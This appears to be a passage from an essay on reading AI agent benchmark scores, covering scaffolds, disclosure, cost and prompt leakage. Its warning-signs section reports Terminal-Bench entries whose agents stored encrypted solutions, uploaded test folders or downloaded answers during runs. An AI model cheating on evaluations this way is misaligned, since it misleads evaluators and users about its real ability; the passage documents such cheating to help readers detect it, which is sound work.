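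The last sentence may well be true. Under the assumptions of the earlier planning example, A finds its own workable plan in about 72% of tasks (0.42/0.58) and B in about 96% (0.53/0.55). The evaluator should read the transcripts before relying on those assumptions.

Even the claim that the checklist helped A more than B is only just defensible. The difference between the two effects is 14 points, with an interval from barely above 0 to 28. A second run of every task would probably be worth the money before anyone relied on that claim in an argument.

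### Questions to ask about a published score

Readers of a published score seldom have three conditions to compare. They can still ask:

1. Does the conclusion concern the model, or the agent that the evaluator tested?
2. Can outsiders read everything the model received, including text that the scaffold added during the run?
3. Who wrote the advice, and had they seen the test tasks or the grader?
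4. Did every model get the same advice, tools and budget?
5. What did each model score without the advice?
6. How many runs crashed or timed out, and did the evaluator count them as failures?
7. Which versions of the scaffold and the tasks produced each of the scores in the comparison?

The sixth question rarely has a published answer. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) inspected 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models and found that none reported failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. They also re-scored saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the scoring rule moved the result by up to 20.9 points.

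Readers usually can't check a score against one reported by someone else. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

### Warning signs

An undisclosed prompt is weak evidence of a problem by itself, because nearly everyone omits something. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the entries in their collection lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The omission is more worrying when a developer enters its own scaffold and scores far above what the same model achieves elsewhere.

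Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several such entries. One agent had encrypted solutions stored in its program. Another uploaded the folder of tests for each task, which its developer described as an accident. A third, ForgeCode, began each task by writing an AGENTS.md file, and in several cases it filled that file with a solution downloaded from the internet. Reading ForgeCode's standing prompt might not have revealed this, since the agent downloaded the solution during the run.

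The case also affects research that uses the leaderboard. To show how much scaffolds matter, Gorinova and colleagues cite Terminal-Bench entries in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.8% in ForgeCode and 58.0% in Claude Code. The 79.8% may predate the maintainers' rescoring of the affected trials, so part of that gap may come from leaked solutions. Their argument still holds without ForgeCode, because the next-best scaffold in their table scored 75.3%.

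NIST recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating and stating the rules in the task prompt. A rule such as "do not look up the solution" is part of the task, so adding it doesn't give the model any strategy.

Advice tuned on the test tasks can be harder to spot than a downloaded solution, because each sentence may look like general good practice. Readers can look for details that would be odd in a general guide, such as a warning about one file format that appears in many of the tasks. A large gain on public tasks that shrinks on hidden ones is stronger evidence of tuning, though the hidden tasks may just be harder.

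Giving a hint to only one model makes a comparison unfair, unless the evaluator was trying to find each model's best performance and put similar effort into all of them. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, runs every model in the same code with no model-specific prompts, wrappers or retry rules, which anyone can confirm in the released source. Its developers also counted how often the scaffold rejected each model's tool calls as badly formed, to check whether the shared interface favoured Anthropic's models. Three models from other companies had lower rejection rates than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the tool format doesn't seem to have been designed around Claude.

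Changing the scaffold between model generations can make models appear to improve more than they did. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, reports that moving the same OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the model had apparently run out of time. Someone who compared last year's model in Terminus 2 with this year's in Codex could therefore mistake a gain of nearly 30 points from a faster scaffold for greater model ability. Changes to the tasks can also raise scores. The same audit found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, and repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points while leaving the ranking of agents almost unchanged.

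### Cost

Price is the obvious objection to running every condition. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 coding tasks cost only $215.79, but one run of ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Most university groups could not afford three times that.

Gorinova and colleagues reply that people lose more by choosing systems based on misleading scores. That may be true for a company about to sign a large contract, but they give no figures, and the academic group that pays for the trials usually isn't the one that benefits.

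Testing the advice on a subset is more practical. In the invented benchmark, the evaluator could run both models on all 200 tasks with the bare prompt and on 100 random tasks in each of the other two conditions, which takes 800 trials instead of 1,200. The 95% interval for A's strategy effect would extend about 14 points either way, just narrow enough to detect the 16-point effect. With 50 tasks it would extend 19 points, and the evaluator would probably miss the effect. A subset can therefore reveal that a checklist has a large effect, but it can't establish that the effect is negligible. The evaluator should draw the subset before seeing any results, preferably with the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the full benchmark.

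Testing only two or three of the models with and without advice also saves money, though it can miss a model that responds unusually. Saved logs let others re-mark old runs cheaply with a new grader, but they don't show what a model would have done without the advice.

An evaluator who lacks the resources for any of this can still report honestly with almost no extra work. They can either test the models without the advice, or keep it and make a claim only about the agent.

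### Leakage

Some evaluators worry that published prompts will end up in training data. A future model might then follow the checklist without being shown it, and evaluators could no longer tell from its bare-prompt score whether it can plan unaided. This is a minor concern for general advice, since the internet already has many instructions to reproduce a bug before fixing it. It is more serious for recorded lessons, because a sentence about the second copy in the overtime file could permanently spoil that task.

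The evaluator can publish general advice in full and withhold anything that reveals part of a solution. Masters and colleagues allow for this in their proposed format for publishing runs, which lets developers release redacted logs, or logs that only approved readers can open, as long as they state what is missing and why.

The evaluator can publish a hash of the withheld text and deposit the original with a third party, such as a university or a government institute. The third party can then tell readers, for example, whether the text contains advice on the decisions the claim is about and whether every model received it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a partial precedent, a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen. That programme protects test data rather than prompts, but the arrangement would be much the same.

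When a model runs on its provider's servers, every trial sends the prompt and the task to the provider. An evaluator who withholds them from the public therefore also needs an agreement that the provider won't keep the data or train on it. If the evaluator plans to retire the benchmark after a year or two, it may be simplest to deposit everything now and publish it at retirement.
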